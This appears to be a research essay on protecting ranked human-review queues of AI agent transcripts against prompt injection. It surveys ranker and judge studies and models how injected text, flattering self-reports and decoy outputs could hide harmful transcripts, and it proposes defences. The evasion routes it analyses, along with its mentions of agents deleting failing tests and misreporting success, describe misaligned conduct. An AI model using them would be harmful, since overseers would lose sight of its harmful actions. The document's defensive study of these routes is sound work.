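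Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the experiment in February 2026, with up to 4,096 cases for each condition. These are the success rates on one dataset for text that tried to change the standard of relevance:

| Ranker | 2025 study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93% | 97% |
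| Qwen3-32B | 98% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The B figures give the models' sizes in billions of parameters. Larger models were generally easier to sway, with a big jump between the 8B and 14B Qwen models. A likely reason is that a model must follow instructions well before a stray instruction can mislead it.

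When Qwen3-1.7B compared two passages, injected text that changed the standard worked only 3% of the time, but text that changed the task worked in almost every case. A ranker that resists one kind of injected text may therefore be vulnerable to another. In lists of four passages, text that changed the task worked 22% to 93% of the time. Those figures are less dependable because the original study's prompt contained an error. Yin and colleagues corrected it, then left that condition out of their later analyses.

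Injected text tended to work less often in longer documents. In the replication, it worked most often on a dataset whose documents averaged 50 words, and less often on one averaging 292 words than on one averaging 161. Yin and colleagues suggest that a longer document dilutes the injected text. But success rates were lower on a dataset averaging 214 words than on the one averaging 292, so length doesn't fully explain the differences. A transcript of 30,000 tokens is dozens of times longer than any of these documents, and the agent may have written much of it.

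Two older Flan-T5 models almost completely resisted both kinds of text when they compared passages in pairs or small sets. They process the whole prompt in both directions before writing an answer, which may help. But they couldn't produce a valid ranked list in this test, so they are not an obvious choice for ranking transcripts.

Larger batches don't seem to protect a ranker from injected text. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same group had Qwen3-8B rank ten product listings and added a fixed piece of text to one of them. The text moved that listing from tenth place to an average position of 3.84. If every attempt had put the listing either first or last, the success rate would be 68%, compared with 38% for the same model in lists of four. The data and prompts differ too much for a strict comparison.

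Newer models vary much more in how easily they are swayed. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models score 898 machine-learning papers from 1 to 10, with and without a hidden instruction to be favourable. Among papers that each model scored below 8 without the instruction, adding it raised the scores of 7% to 13% with GPT-5.4, depending on the conference, and 9% to 13% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it raised the scores of 73% to 79%.

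Resistance can also differ greatly between models from one company. With OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini, the instruction raised the scores of 26% to 96% of these papers, far more than with GPT-5.4. But Google's two newer models were about as easy to sway as its older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The low figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are encouraging, and some of those rises may be ordinary variation between runs. However, Li and colleagues tested these models with one simple instruction, so the results don't show how GPT-5.4 would respond to a better one. They also asked for scores instead of rankings. Nobody appears to have published a listwise version of this test on GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2.

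### Search tests promotion, but an audit fears demotion

In all of these experiments, the injected text is meant to raise a document's rank. The writer of a harmful transcript would want to lower its rank, and nobody appears to have measured how well injected text can do that with a listwise ranker.

Demotion could be easier than promotion, because a promoted document has to rank above all the others in its batch, while a harmful output can escape review by ranking below a few harmless ones. But a ranker looking for misbehaviour might treat text that tries to influence it as evidence of misbehaviour and put the output first. In search, such text is no particular reason to rank a document lower. Success rates from search could therefore overstate or understate how often the text would work in an audit.

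In the product-listing experiment, the injected text altered the listings so much that the first-stage search often stopped finding them. In about 41% of cases, the listing with the fixed text was no longer among the ten that the ranker received. This protects shoppers from a dishonest seller, but in an audit it would let the output escape review.

The nearest tests of demotion use safety judges, which read one answer at a time. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and added text to each without removing any of the harmful content. This is the share of harmful answers that each judge called safe:

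| Judge | Original answers | Request to call the answer safe | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 6% | 28% |
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 50% | 90% |

WildGuard was the most accurate of the four on the original answers and the least accurate after the change. The direct request had almost no effect on any of them. Adding harmless text had a much larger effect. When Eiras and colleagues made the added text much longer, HarmBench's judge missed 94% of the harmful answers instead of 12%. This is worrying for audits because a harmful action in a transcript often already has hundreds of routine steps around it.

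These judges are small and date from 2024, and the test included only 50 harmful answers. But other judges have failed completely too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that another project tried 15 attack techniques and found that the optimised ones could make judges call every harmful output safe.

### Text that contains no instruction

The harmless text in Eiras and colleagues' experiment contained no instructions for the judge. An agent could have a similar effect by giving a flattering account of its work.

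*Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the agent's stated reasoning in 800 transcripts of web tasks, but left its actions and what it saw on the screen unchanged. This raised the rate at which judges wrongly accepted a failed task by up to 90%. Invented signs of progress misled the judges more than changes of style did. Instructing the judges more carefully and giving them more computation reduced the problem but did not remove it.

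This experiment is the most relevant to an audit because it used agent transcripts and made bad work look acceptable. An agent that deletes a failing test and reports success does much the same thing. But the judges decided whether a task had succeeded, which is different from comparing how harmful ten transcripts are.

AI reviews of scientific papers show a similar effect. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that kept a paper's methods, data and results fixed and repeatedly rewrote its presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. The rewriting succeeded 75.1% of the time across three reviewer models and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. The reviewers sometimes softened or dropped their criticism of weaknesses that were still there.

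*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much feedback helps sellers raise their products in a model's ranking. The same attacking model moved a product up more than three times as many places when it could test its text on the ranker as when it could not.

An agent doesn't normally learn where the ranker put its transcript. It could learn indirectly if the developer used the rankings in training. Training would then reward any wording that kept transcripts low in the audit queue, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

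### Why more trials do not help

In the terms of the earlier error model, injected text creates bias, which averaging can't remove. Take an output with an expected position of 1.27 in batches of ten. It would eventually rank about 300th of 10,000, comfortably inside a first round that keeps 940. Suppose it contains text that makes the ranker put it last in a share q of its batches. Its expected position is then

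1.27(1 − q) + 10q.

| Share of batches in which the text works | Expected position | Eventual place among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.27 | about 300th |
| 5% | 1.71 | about 800th |
| 10% | 2.14 | about 1,300th |
| 25% | 3.45 | about 2,700th |
| 50% | 5.64 | about 5,200th |

Text that works half the time moves the output to the middle of the queue, and more trials don't move it back. The standard error of the mean falls from about 1.4 after ten trials to 0.6 after 50, but the mean still settles at 5.6. Text that works in only 7% of batches is enough to push the output out of the top 940 in the long run.

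Text that pushes an output down to tenth place in just one of ten trials will usually keep it from being audited. Even if the output comes first in the other nine, its mean position is 1.9, and a first round that keeps 940 outputs would drop those with a mean above about 1.8. If the text works half the time, the chance that it fails in all ten trials is about one in 1,000. A judge that scored the output once would still catch it half the time if the text fooled it at the same rate. Ranking an output ten times and averaging can therefore be worse against this kind of text than judging it once.

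Raink keeps half the outputs after each round, which improves the output's chances, but not by enough. The output has roughly an even chance of surviving each round and must survive six to reach the last 156, so its chance of getting that far is under 2%.

The usual statistics fail here because the errors are no longer independent. Within a batch, injected text can decide all nine of an output's comparisons. Shuffling changes the other outputs and their order between trials, but the injected text stays in its output and can bias every trial.

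Comparing the rankings from two halves of the trials won't reveal the problem either, because both halves contain the same bias. An output that ranks last every time looks like the most clearly harmless one that week, whereas one that alternates between first and last place looks odd.

An output's median rank is harder to manipulate than its mean rank, because the median hardly moves until the text has worked in about half the trials. If the text works in 30% of batches, it has a 15% chance of working in at least half of ten trials, but only a 0.2% chance of working in at least half of 50. If it works in more than 50% of batches, extra trials make it more likely to move the median. But medians are too coarse to fill a review queue. In batches of ten, any output that comes first more than half the time has a median of 1. About 740 of the 10,000 outputs would do so, and reviewers with time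 for 200 would need another way to choose among them.

How much a median helps also depends on whether the text works some of the time on every document or every time on some documents, which a success rate doesn't show. The 38% for Qwen3-8B could mean that the text works on any given document in 38% of batches, in which case a median over many trials would undo nearly all the damage. But if the text works every time on 38% of documents and never on the rest, the median wouldn't help with any of that 38%.

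*GEO-Bench* provides some evidence that text written to sway a ranker can work even when the list is shuffled. Nimase and colleagues tested 729 products and other items in lists of seven to ten, ranking each list in ten random orders and taking each item's median rank. The strongest method, which used feedback from the ranker, moved 24% of the items to first place, so the text must have worked in at least half of the orders for each of those items. A method that only rewrote the description, without consulting the ranker, moved 22%. Each list kept the same items throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the text would still work if the other items changed.

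The exact figures deserve caution because they vary with the test. Nimase and colleagues scored texts from one earlier method with that method's own evaluation script and found an average gain of 0.25, where 1 would mean moving from last place to first. Under their shared test, the same texts gained 0.05. The shared test used ten shuffled orders, but it also used a different prompt and list format, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from shuffling.

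Dividing the trials among rankers from different companies helps only if the text fails on some of them. Suppose it always works on one ranker out of three and never on the others. The mean position of the output in the table then rises from 1.27 to 4.18, or about 3,500th place, while the median of the three rankers' averages stays at 1.27. However, text that works on one model often works on others. In *GEO-Bench*, text that an attacker had refined on a Llama model gained 0.179 on that model, 0.160 on a Qwen model and 0.187 on a Mistral model. The gain was substantially smaller only on GPT-4o-mini, at 0.096.

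### The other outputs in the batch

Injected text also affects honest outputs in the same batch. If a share p of the queue contains injected text, an honest output in a batch of ten has a 1 − (1 − p)⁹ chance of being ranked alongside at least one output that contains it. This chance is 9% when p is 1%, and 61% when p is 10%.

The simplest effect is a small shift in the ranks of the other outputs in the batch. An output that wrongly takes first place pushes each honest one down a place, and one that wrongly drops to last lets the outputs it should have beaten move up. Like other batch effects, this evens out over very many trials.

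How far injected outputs push down an honest one over ten trials depends partly on luck. If 1% of the queue consists of outputs that always come first, an honest output will share a list with 0.9 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about the same size. Each one it shares a list with adds 0.1 to its mean position. The scatter in that mean, about 0.09, is as large as the gap between the outputs that belong in 100th and 200th place. If 10% of the queue consists of such outputs, the scatter is three times as large. More trials reduce this error but not the bias in the injected output's own position.

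Injected text can also make the ranker return an unusable list, in which case all ten outputs in the batch lose that trial unless a retry succeeds. The success rates in the replication exclude these failures because they count only valid answers. Llama-3.3-70B returned a usable list in 4,043 of 4,096 cases when the text tried to change the model's standard of relevance, but in only 2,919 when the text tried to change its task. If 10% of outputs contained text that tried to change the task, and 29% of the batches with at least one such output failed, an honest output would lose about 18% of its trials.

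Research on product ranking usually assumes that an attacker has limited reach. In *SCI-Defense* (2026), for example, the attacker controls only one listing. An audit of a developer's own agents is different because the same model may have written every output in the queue. If that model starts regularly adding text that sways rankers, the share of outputs with such text could rise from almost nothing to most of the queue after a single update.

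### Decoys that fill the queue

An agent doesn't have to hide a harmful transcript if it can fill the reviewers' time with harmless ones. These decoys rank near the top because they contain injected text or look suspicious. The search experiments apply more directly to decoys than to hidden transcripts, since a decoy has to move up the list, although this list ranks outputs by suspected harm instead of relevance.

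Suppose again that 20 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and reviewers read 200. With an AUROC of 0.95 and bell-shaped scores, they would normally receive 12 of the 20. If decoys always take the top places, the numbers change as follows:

| Decoys | Places left for other outputs | Harmful outputs in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 12 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 150 | 50 | 8 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

The first 150 decoys push only four harmful outputs out of the audit, because a good ranker puts many of the harmful ones near the top, but the next 50 push out all the rest. Two hundred decoys are 2% of the queue, which is not many for an agent that runs thousands of tasks a week.

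A second experiment by Yin and colleagues tested how decoys affect ranking quality. BM25 retrieved 100 web passages for each query, and a model used setwise ranking, four passages at a time, to find the best ones. The researchers injected text into every irrelevant passage and none of the relevant ones. Across 15 models, the average nDCG@10 fell from 0.658 to 0.295, below the 0.506 that BM25 scored without reranking.

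The average understates how badly most of the models did because it includes the two Flan-T5 models, which resisted, and a very small Gemma model that could hardly rank even without interference. The scores of the other 12 fell from 0.691 to 0.235 on average.

Yin and colleagues consider these conditions unlikely in practice, because an attacker would have to know which passages were irrelevant and alter all of them. This objection is reasonable for web search, where thousands of unconnected people write the pages, but weaker for an audit. Each run of an agent has some information about whether it has done anything wrong, so the runs could meet these conditions without communicating if they shared a tendency to draw attention to themselves when they had behaved well.

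Crude decoys would expose the agent, since reviewers who opened 200 harmless transcripts full of text addressed to the ranker would know something was wrong. Subtler decoys would be harder to recognise. For example, an agent might edit test files for good reasons but describe the edits evasively. The reviewers would see a week of false alarms and might conclude that the ranker was imprecise or the agent was safe.

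### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

People have already written text to sway AI readers of real documents. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had put instructions to AI reviewers, hidden from human readers, in papers posted on the preprint server arXiv. Lin searched for similar wording and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had reported (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). Most of the instructions asked for a favourable review or a recommendation to accept the paper. Three papers supplied a detailed outline of the strengths to praise and the minor weaknesses to mention.

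Many of the instructions were identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would use an instruction that didn't benefit the author.

Eighteen is a lower bound because the search could find only public papers that still contained wording Lin knew to look for. Authors could have added an instruction for the confidential review and removed it before posting the paper. Lin also searched four other preprint servers and found nothing, which may mean the practice had not spread beyond fields close to computer science.

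It is much less clear that these particular instructions worked. In a test described in *Publish to Perish* (2025), a language model ignored the part of one instruction about leaving out criticism, and its review would have been very positive without the instruction. In Lin's own test, the hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

Lin also cites a success rate of 98.6% for hidden instructions, but this seems to measure how often models obey hidden text, not how often it improves a paper's score. Wang and colleagues give the same figure for an experiment in which hidden text made a model insert a particular citation in its review, so that conference organisers could catch reviewers who used AI. The results from Li and colleagues are a better guide to the effect on scores, and they range from rare success to success on most papers, depending on the model.

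These instructions are worded for peer review, so they would probably have little effect on a safety ranking if an agent happened to download one of the papers. But expecting an AI to read the paper was enough to make people write them, even without access to the reviewers' models and, as far as anyone knows, without feedback from them.

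## What protects a ranked review queue against such outputs?

Averaging over shuffled batches assumes that an output affects the others in its batch only by ranking above or below them. It also assumes that the ranker's mistakes vary from trial to trial, and that nobody writes outputs to influence the ranking. Injected text can break all three assumptions, and no single remedy restores them all. Researchers have tested most of the remedies on product listings, documents or language-model judges, but none on an audit queue.

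### Keeping outputs apart

Scoring outputs in separate calls protects the rest of the batch, but injected text can still change the score of its own output. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave models one long document per call, such as a paper to review or a code change to approve. They added a passage written as if it came from someone in authority, such as the conference organisers or a senior engineer. Averaged over four tasks, GPT-5.6 gave the result the passage was meant to produce 61% of the time, compared with 8% when the passage was absent. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 98% and 10%.

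A developer can get a similar separation within one call by changing how the model reads the batch. A language model normally processes each word using all the words before it, including those in earlier outputs. InvariRank, a ranker presented in *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026), lets the model use only the instructions and the candidate itself when processing each candidate. It also gives every candidate the same position numbers, as if each came straight after the instructions.

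When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could not look across candidates in lists of 25 films, its rankings of the same list in different orders had a Kendall correlation of 0.988, compared with 0.886 when it could. However, nDCG@10 fell from 0.849 to 0.817. Most of the stability came from blocking the other candidates, since the position numbers alone gave a correlation of only 0.539.

InvariRank compares candidates during training, but when it ranks, each score depends only on the instructions and the candidate's own text. This makes it closer to pointwise scoring in a single call than to listwise ranking, and it loses the side-by-side comparison that is the main reason to use lists. Text in an output can still affect that output's score. Nobody appears to have tested InvariRank with injected text, and developers need access to the model's internals to use it.

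*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go et al., 2026) compares eight ways to stop the order of options from affecting a model's choice. Blocking attention between options removed the effect entirely. Training the model with the block did not lower average accuracy, while adding it afterwards lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Averaging over eight random orders only reduced the gap between average and worst-order accuracy, from 10.4 points to 3.5. But the blocked design does not completely isolate the options, because a final token still attends to all of them before the model scores them. Injected text in one option could presumably still affect the scores of the others.

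### Screening for text addressed to the ranker

A developer can screen outputs for text meant to influence an assessor and send any flagged outputs to a person, so the ranker no longer has to resist the flagged text. An online shop that uses *SCI-Defense* moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking. An audit should instead prioritize flagged outputs, because an attempt to sway the ranker is itself a reason for a person to read the output.

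Published detection rates vary widely. *SCI-Defense* uses a judge to score each listing or web page for persuasive devices, such as stacked endorsements or a story that leads to a verdict. Nimase and colleagues also used a judge on product listings, setting its threshold to flag 6% of the originals. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tests four detectors, including GPT-5.5, on a mixture of 47,611 attacks and harmless inputs. *LongPIBench* tests nine detectors on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens.

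| Test | Harmless texts flagged | Manipulated texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| *SCI-Defense*, judge | 1.2% | 90% and 96%, for two kinds of attack |
| Nimase and colleagues, judge | 6% | 10% to 76%, for the six strongest rewriting styles |
| Lan and colleagues, four detectors | 1% | 0.9% to 12.5% |
| *LongPIBench*, PIShield (2025) | 0% | 15% to 87% |
| *LongPIBench*, DataSentinel (2025) | 54% to 100% | 86% to 100% |
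| *LongPIBench*, Prompt Guard 2 | 41% to 95% | 95% to 100% |

The best result may not carry over to transcripts. On web pages, *SCI-Defense* caught only 50% of one kind of attack and 77% of the other, because arguments for an informational page sound less like a sales pitch. Its most useful signal was a narrative that leads the reader step by step to a conclusion, and without that signal it caught 59% and 40% overall. An honest agent's closing report usually has the same structure, so I expect many more false alarms on transcripts.

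In a queue of 100,000 outputs, even a 1.2% false-alarm rate means flagging 1,200 harmless ones, more than twice as many as reviewers with time for 500 can read. PIShield's rate of zero was measured on about 400 clean documents, so the true rate could be as high as 0.75%, or 750 false alarms in the same queue.

Lan and colleagues also tried sending uncertain inputs to a second model for review. To bring missed attacks below 1%, they had to send it about 92% of all inputs. That figure overstates the problem for an audit, because 88% of their inputs were attacks, while most inputs in a real queue are harmless. The low detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate are more worrying, since they don't depend on how common attacks are.

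Thresholds also transfer badly between datasets. At its default threshold, Prompt Guard 2 missed more than 90% of attacks in Lan and colleagues' test. In *LongPIBench*, it missed almost none but flagged most of the clean documents. Nimase and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of the originals in four datasets, but it flagged 43% of the originals in a fifth. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) describes a judge whose scores separated one type of attack from harmless text, but it still missed 81% of those attacks because their scores fell below a threshold set on a different type. An audit can avoid part of this problem by sorting outputs by the screen's score and reading a fixed number from the top.

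A judge used as a screen has the same weakness as the ranker, because the text it reads can contain instructions aimed at it. In Biswas's test, adding such an instruction raised the judge's miss rate from 71% to 81%, while two plain classifiers missed fewer attacks. The judge was still the stronger detector overall, so it makes sense to run both. The rates in the table for *SCI-Defense* and for Nimase and colleagues' judge are probably optimistic, because those attackers wrote their text without knowing about the screen. When *SCI-Defense* tested text that blended persuasive devices too subtly for any one to stand out, the judge caught only 26% of it. Screens will also miss text that describes bad work flatteringly without addressing the ranker or the judge.

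### Rankers with different weaknesses

Dividing the trials among models from several companies helps only if text written for one model fails on another, which seems to depend on how the text was produced.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used automated optimisation to find strings of tokens that worked against Qwen3-4B. The strings succeeded 61% of the time on that model and 25% on a larger Qwen model. They largely failed on models from other companies, where the highest success rate was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

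Attacks from a public competition transferred much better. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus only 1% to 5% of the time. A mixed panel should therefore include the most resistant model available, and adding weaker ones gives limited protection against text that has already beaten it. Both studies attacked agents carrying out tasks, though, and a ranker might behave differently.

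In tests on LLM judges, using a committee of models clearly reduced attack success. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) reports that committees of different models lowered it by 20 to 47 percentage points compared with single models. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the same kind of attack succeeded 39% of the time against three models and 27% against five. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), gives attack success rates of 10% to 19% for seven models and 32% to 67% for single defences. These figures probably come from one line of experiments, so they are weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

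Protection also depends on how the developer combines the rankers. If three rankers each produce a list and reviewers read the top of all three, an output must sway every ranker to stay hidden. Text that has swayed the most resistant ranker, and sways each of the others 44% to 81% of the time, would escape all three 19% to 66% of the time, assuming the results on the other two are independent. This arrangement makes decoys easier, because a decoy needs to sway only one ranker, but decoys that sway only one can fill only that ranker's third of the places.

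Differences in design between rankers may matter more than differences in which company made them. Nimase and colleagues compared four language models with a cross-encoder, a smaller model that only scores how well one text matches a query. Largely the same rewriting methods worked best on all four language models, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but the correlations between the language models and the cross-encoder were 0.17 to 0.59. Adding quotations raised a product's rank with every language model and lowered it with the cross-encoder. Text that an attacker had refined using the ranker's feedback raised products' ranks with both kinds of ranker.

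The Flan-T5 models that resisted injected text in Yin and colleagues' experiments have an encoder-decoder design, which is unusual among current language models. When the models compared items in pairs or small sets, the text swayed the larger Flan-T5 about 3% of the time, against 56% for Qwen3-1.7B. The Flan-T5 models couldn't produce valid ranked lists with the prompt used in that test, but other researchers have written prompts that let such models rank lists. A different design isn't always enough, since a Qwen model that uses only part of its network for each word was as easy to sway as an ordinary model of similar size.

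### Evidence the agent did not write

An agent controls how it describes its work, but it has less control over what the surrounding system records. A program can extract from those records the commands the agent ran, the files it deleted, the addresses it contacted and the result of each test. The developer can then rank the outputs a second time using only this information and send people the outputs that rank high on either list.

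The records also allow a direct check for contradictions. If an agent reports that all tests pass but the test program's log shows two failures, or fewer tests than before, a person should read the transcript. *SCI-Defense* includes a small version of this check, which compares claims in a listing with the product's recorded star rating. The check is one of three signals in a filter that raised detection of keyword-stuffed listings from 8% to 25% but did not help against the main attacks. This is only weak evidence that checking for contradictions works, partly because nobody measured the check by itself.

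This remedy assumes that the agent can't alter the records, so the system should store them somewhere the agent has no permission to write. Passing along raw tool results whole is also unsafe, since a web page that the agent opened may contain injected text. Fields with a fixed format, such as a file path or a pass-or-fail result, leave less room for injected text. Some harm, such as dangerous advice to a user, leaves no trace in a log because the evidence is in what the agent wrote.

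### A check on the rest of the batch

Repeating outputs across random batches helps to look for text that disturbs the ranking of a whole batch. Suppose output X appears in ten batches of ten outputs each. For each batch, a program removes X from the finished ranking and compares the order of the other nine outputs with the order predicted from their positions in other trials. The two orders should roughly match if X is an ordinary output, but they may differ more than usual if X contains text that changes the ranker's criteria.

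No published test of this check seems to exist, so this estimate is an inference. Nine outputs make 36 pairs. Suppose 70% of the pairs in ordinary batches match the order from other trials, but only 55% do in the ten batches with X. If the batches are independent, the difference is about 3.6 standard errors. Fewer than 20 of 100,000 honest outputs would show a drop that large by chance.

In practice, most batches contain nine routine outputs that the ranker puts in nearly random order, so there is little order for a suspect output to disturb. A better version of the test would use a fixed panel of nine outputs with a clear order from harmful to harmless. The ranker orders the panel ten times alone and ten times with the suspect added, using the same ten shuffles. The runs without a suspect can be reused for every suspect, so checking 500 suspects takes about 5,000 calls.

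Text that moves only its own output won't show up in the panel, because the other nine outputs stay in order. To detect such text, the developer can remove the suspicious passage and rank the output again in the same batches. If the output jumps from last place to first, the passage caused its low rank. Nimase and colleagues measured manipulation in almost the same way, ranking each list in the same ten orders with the original and the edited description, but they tracked only the edited item. A change in the panel's order or a jump in the output's rank is a reason to read the output, but neither proves deception, since an unusual honest output might also change how the ranker ranks its neighbours.

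### When someone adapts to the queue

A ranking that works well against accidental harm may do badly against an opponent who knows how it works. Shuffling the batches doesn't help, because averaging many trials is meant to remove the randomness and produce the same queue every time.

Security researchers have modeled audits as a game between the auditor and the person under audit. Blocki and colleagues were the first to do so, according to *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019). *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to hospital records. On a working day, staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center opened patient records about 1.8 million times, which set off more than 30,000 alerts. If privacy officers always start with the most serious type of alert, an employee who wants to snoop can do so in a way that sets off a type the officers never reach.

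In this model, the auditor commits to a policy that potential offenders see before they act. The policy limits how many alerts of each type the auditor reads and picks the order of the types at random, with probabilities chosen in advance. The chance of detection is roughly the fraction of alerts of the relevant type that the auditor reads.

Suppose reviewers have time to read 350 flagged outputs a week, and 500 are flagged for changing permissions and 1,000 for weakening tests. If reviewers always read the permission changes first, the chance of detection is 70% for changing permissions and zero for weakening tests. An agent that knew this would weaken tests. If reviewers instead read 117 permission changes and 233 weakened tests, picked at random within each type, the chance is about 23% for both, so neither is safer for the agent. If one type does more damage, the auditor can give it a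 larger share of the reviews.

Yan and colleagues' offenders also weigh up whether to act at all. With a detection chance P, the expected payoff is

(1 − P) × gain − P × penalty − cost of acting.

If the penalty is four times the gain and the act itself has no other drawback, misbehaviour stops being worthwhile once P, the probability of being caught, passes 20%. Such a penalty might deter a hospital employee, who could lose their job. Nobody knows what would work as a penalty for an AI agent, so auditors shouldn't count on deterrence and should judge an audit policy by what it catches.

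Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, assume an even stronger attacker, who knows the defender's policy for choosing alerts, the current alerts and every past investigation, but not which alerts the defender will pick this time. They repeatedly trained a defender and an attacker against each other to find a randomised policy that works against such an attacker. On network intrusion and fraud data, this policy beat the alternatives in nearly all cases, even when the defender had misjudged the attacker.

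An agent usually knows far less than this. But if the developer used the rankings in training, every copy of the model could learn which problems the ranking misses. Choosing some outputs for review at random is a simple precaution, as long as the agent can't predict or influence the draw.

### Splitting 500 readings

Purely random selection ignores the useful information in the ranking, so an audit needs to combine selection methods. For example, in a set of 100,000 outputs with 20 harmful ones, and a ranker with an AUROC of 0.95 and bell-shaped scores, reviewers could read the top 350 outputs in the ranking, 100 from the screen and 50 chosen at random.

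For the screened share, a program moves every flagged output to a separate queue, cuts out the suspicious passage and ranks what remains. People read the top 100, with the passage restored. Cutting out the passage is assumed to work half the time, in line with *LongPIBench*, where finding and removing injected text lowered its success rate from 94–100% to 32–56%.

The table gives the expected number of harmful outputs that reach a reviewer. The strong screen catches 90% of injected text and wrongly flags 1.2% of honest outputs, as in the better results for product listings. The weak screen catches 12.5% and wrongly flags 1%, like the best detector in Lan and colleagues' test.

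| Situation | All 500 from the ranking | Split, strong screen | Split, weak screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Injected text hides ten harmful outputs from the ranker | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Injected text puts 500 decoys at the top | 0 | 7 | 0 |

With a strong screen, the split gives up about one harmful output in a week when no outputs are written to sway the ranker, and loses almost nothing when some are. With a weak screen, it gives up the same amount and gains almost nothing. A developer should therefore measure its screen on its own transcripts, with planted examples, before giving it a fifth of the budget. Neither screen helps against decoys that merely look suspicious. A cap on each type of behaviour limits these decoys unless they imitate every type at once.

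The 50 random readings hardly affect the table. If they are spread over the whole queue, a hidden output has a 0.05% chance of being read. They help more if the developer draws them from a smaller group whose membership the agent's words can't affect, such as outputs with high-impact tool calls in their logs. If that group has 2,000 outputs, each has a 2.5% chance of being read. With ten hidden outputs in the group, the chance that a reviewer reads at least one is 22% per week and 95% over 12 weeks. One find can lead to others, because the developer can search all its stored transcripts for the same trick.
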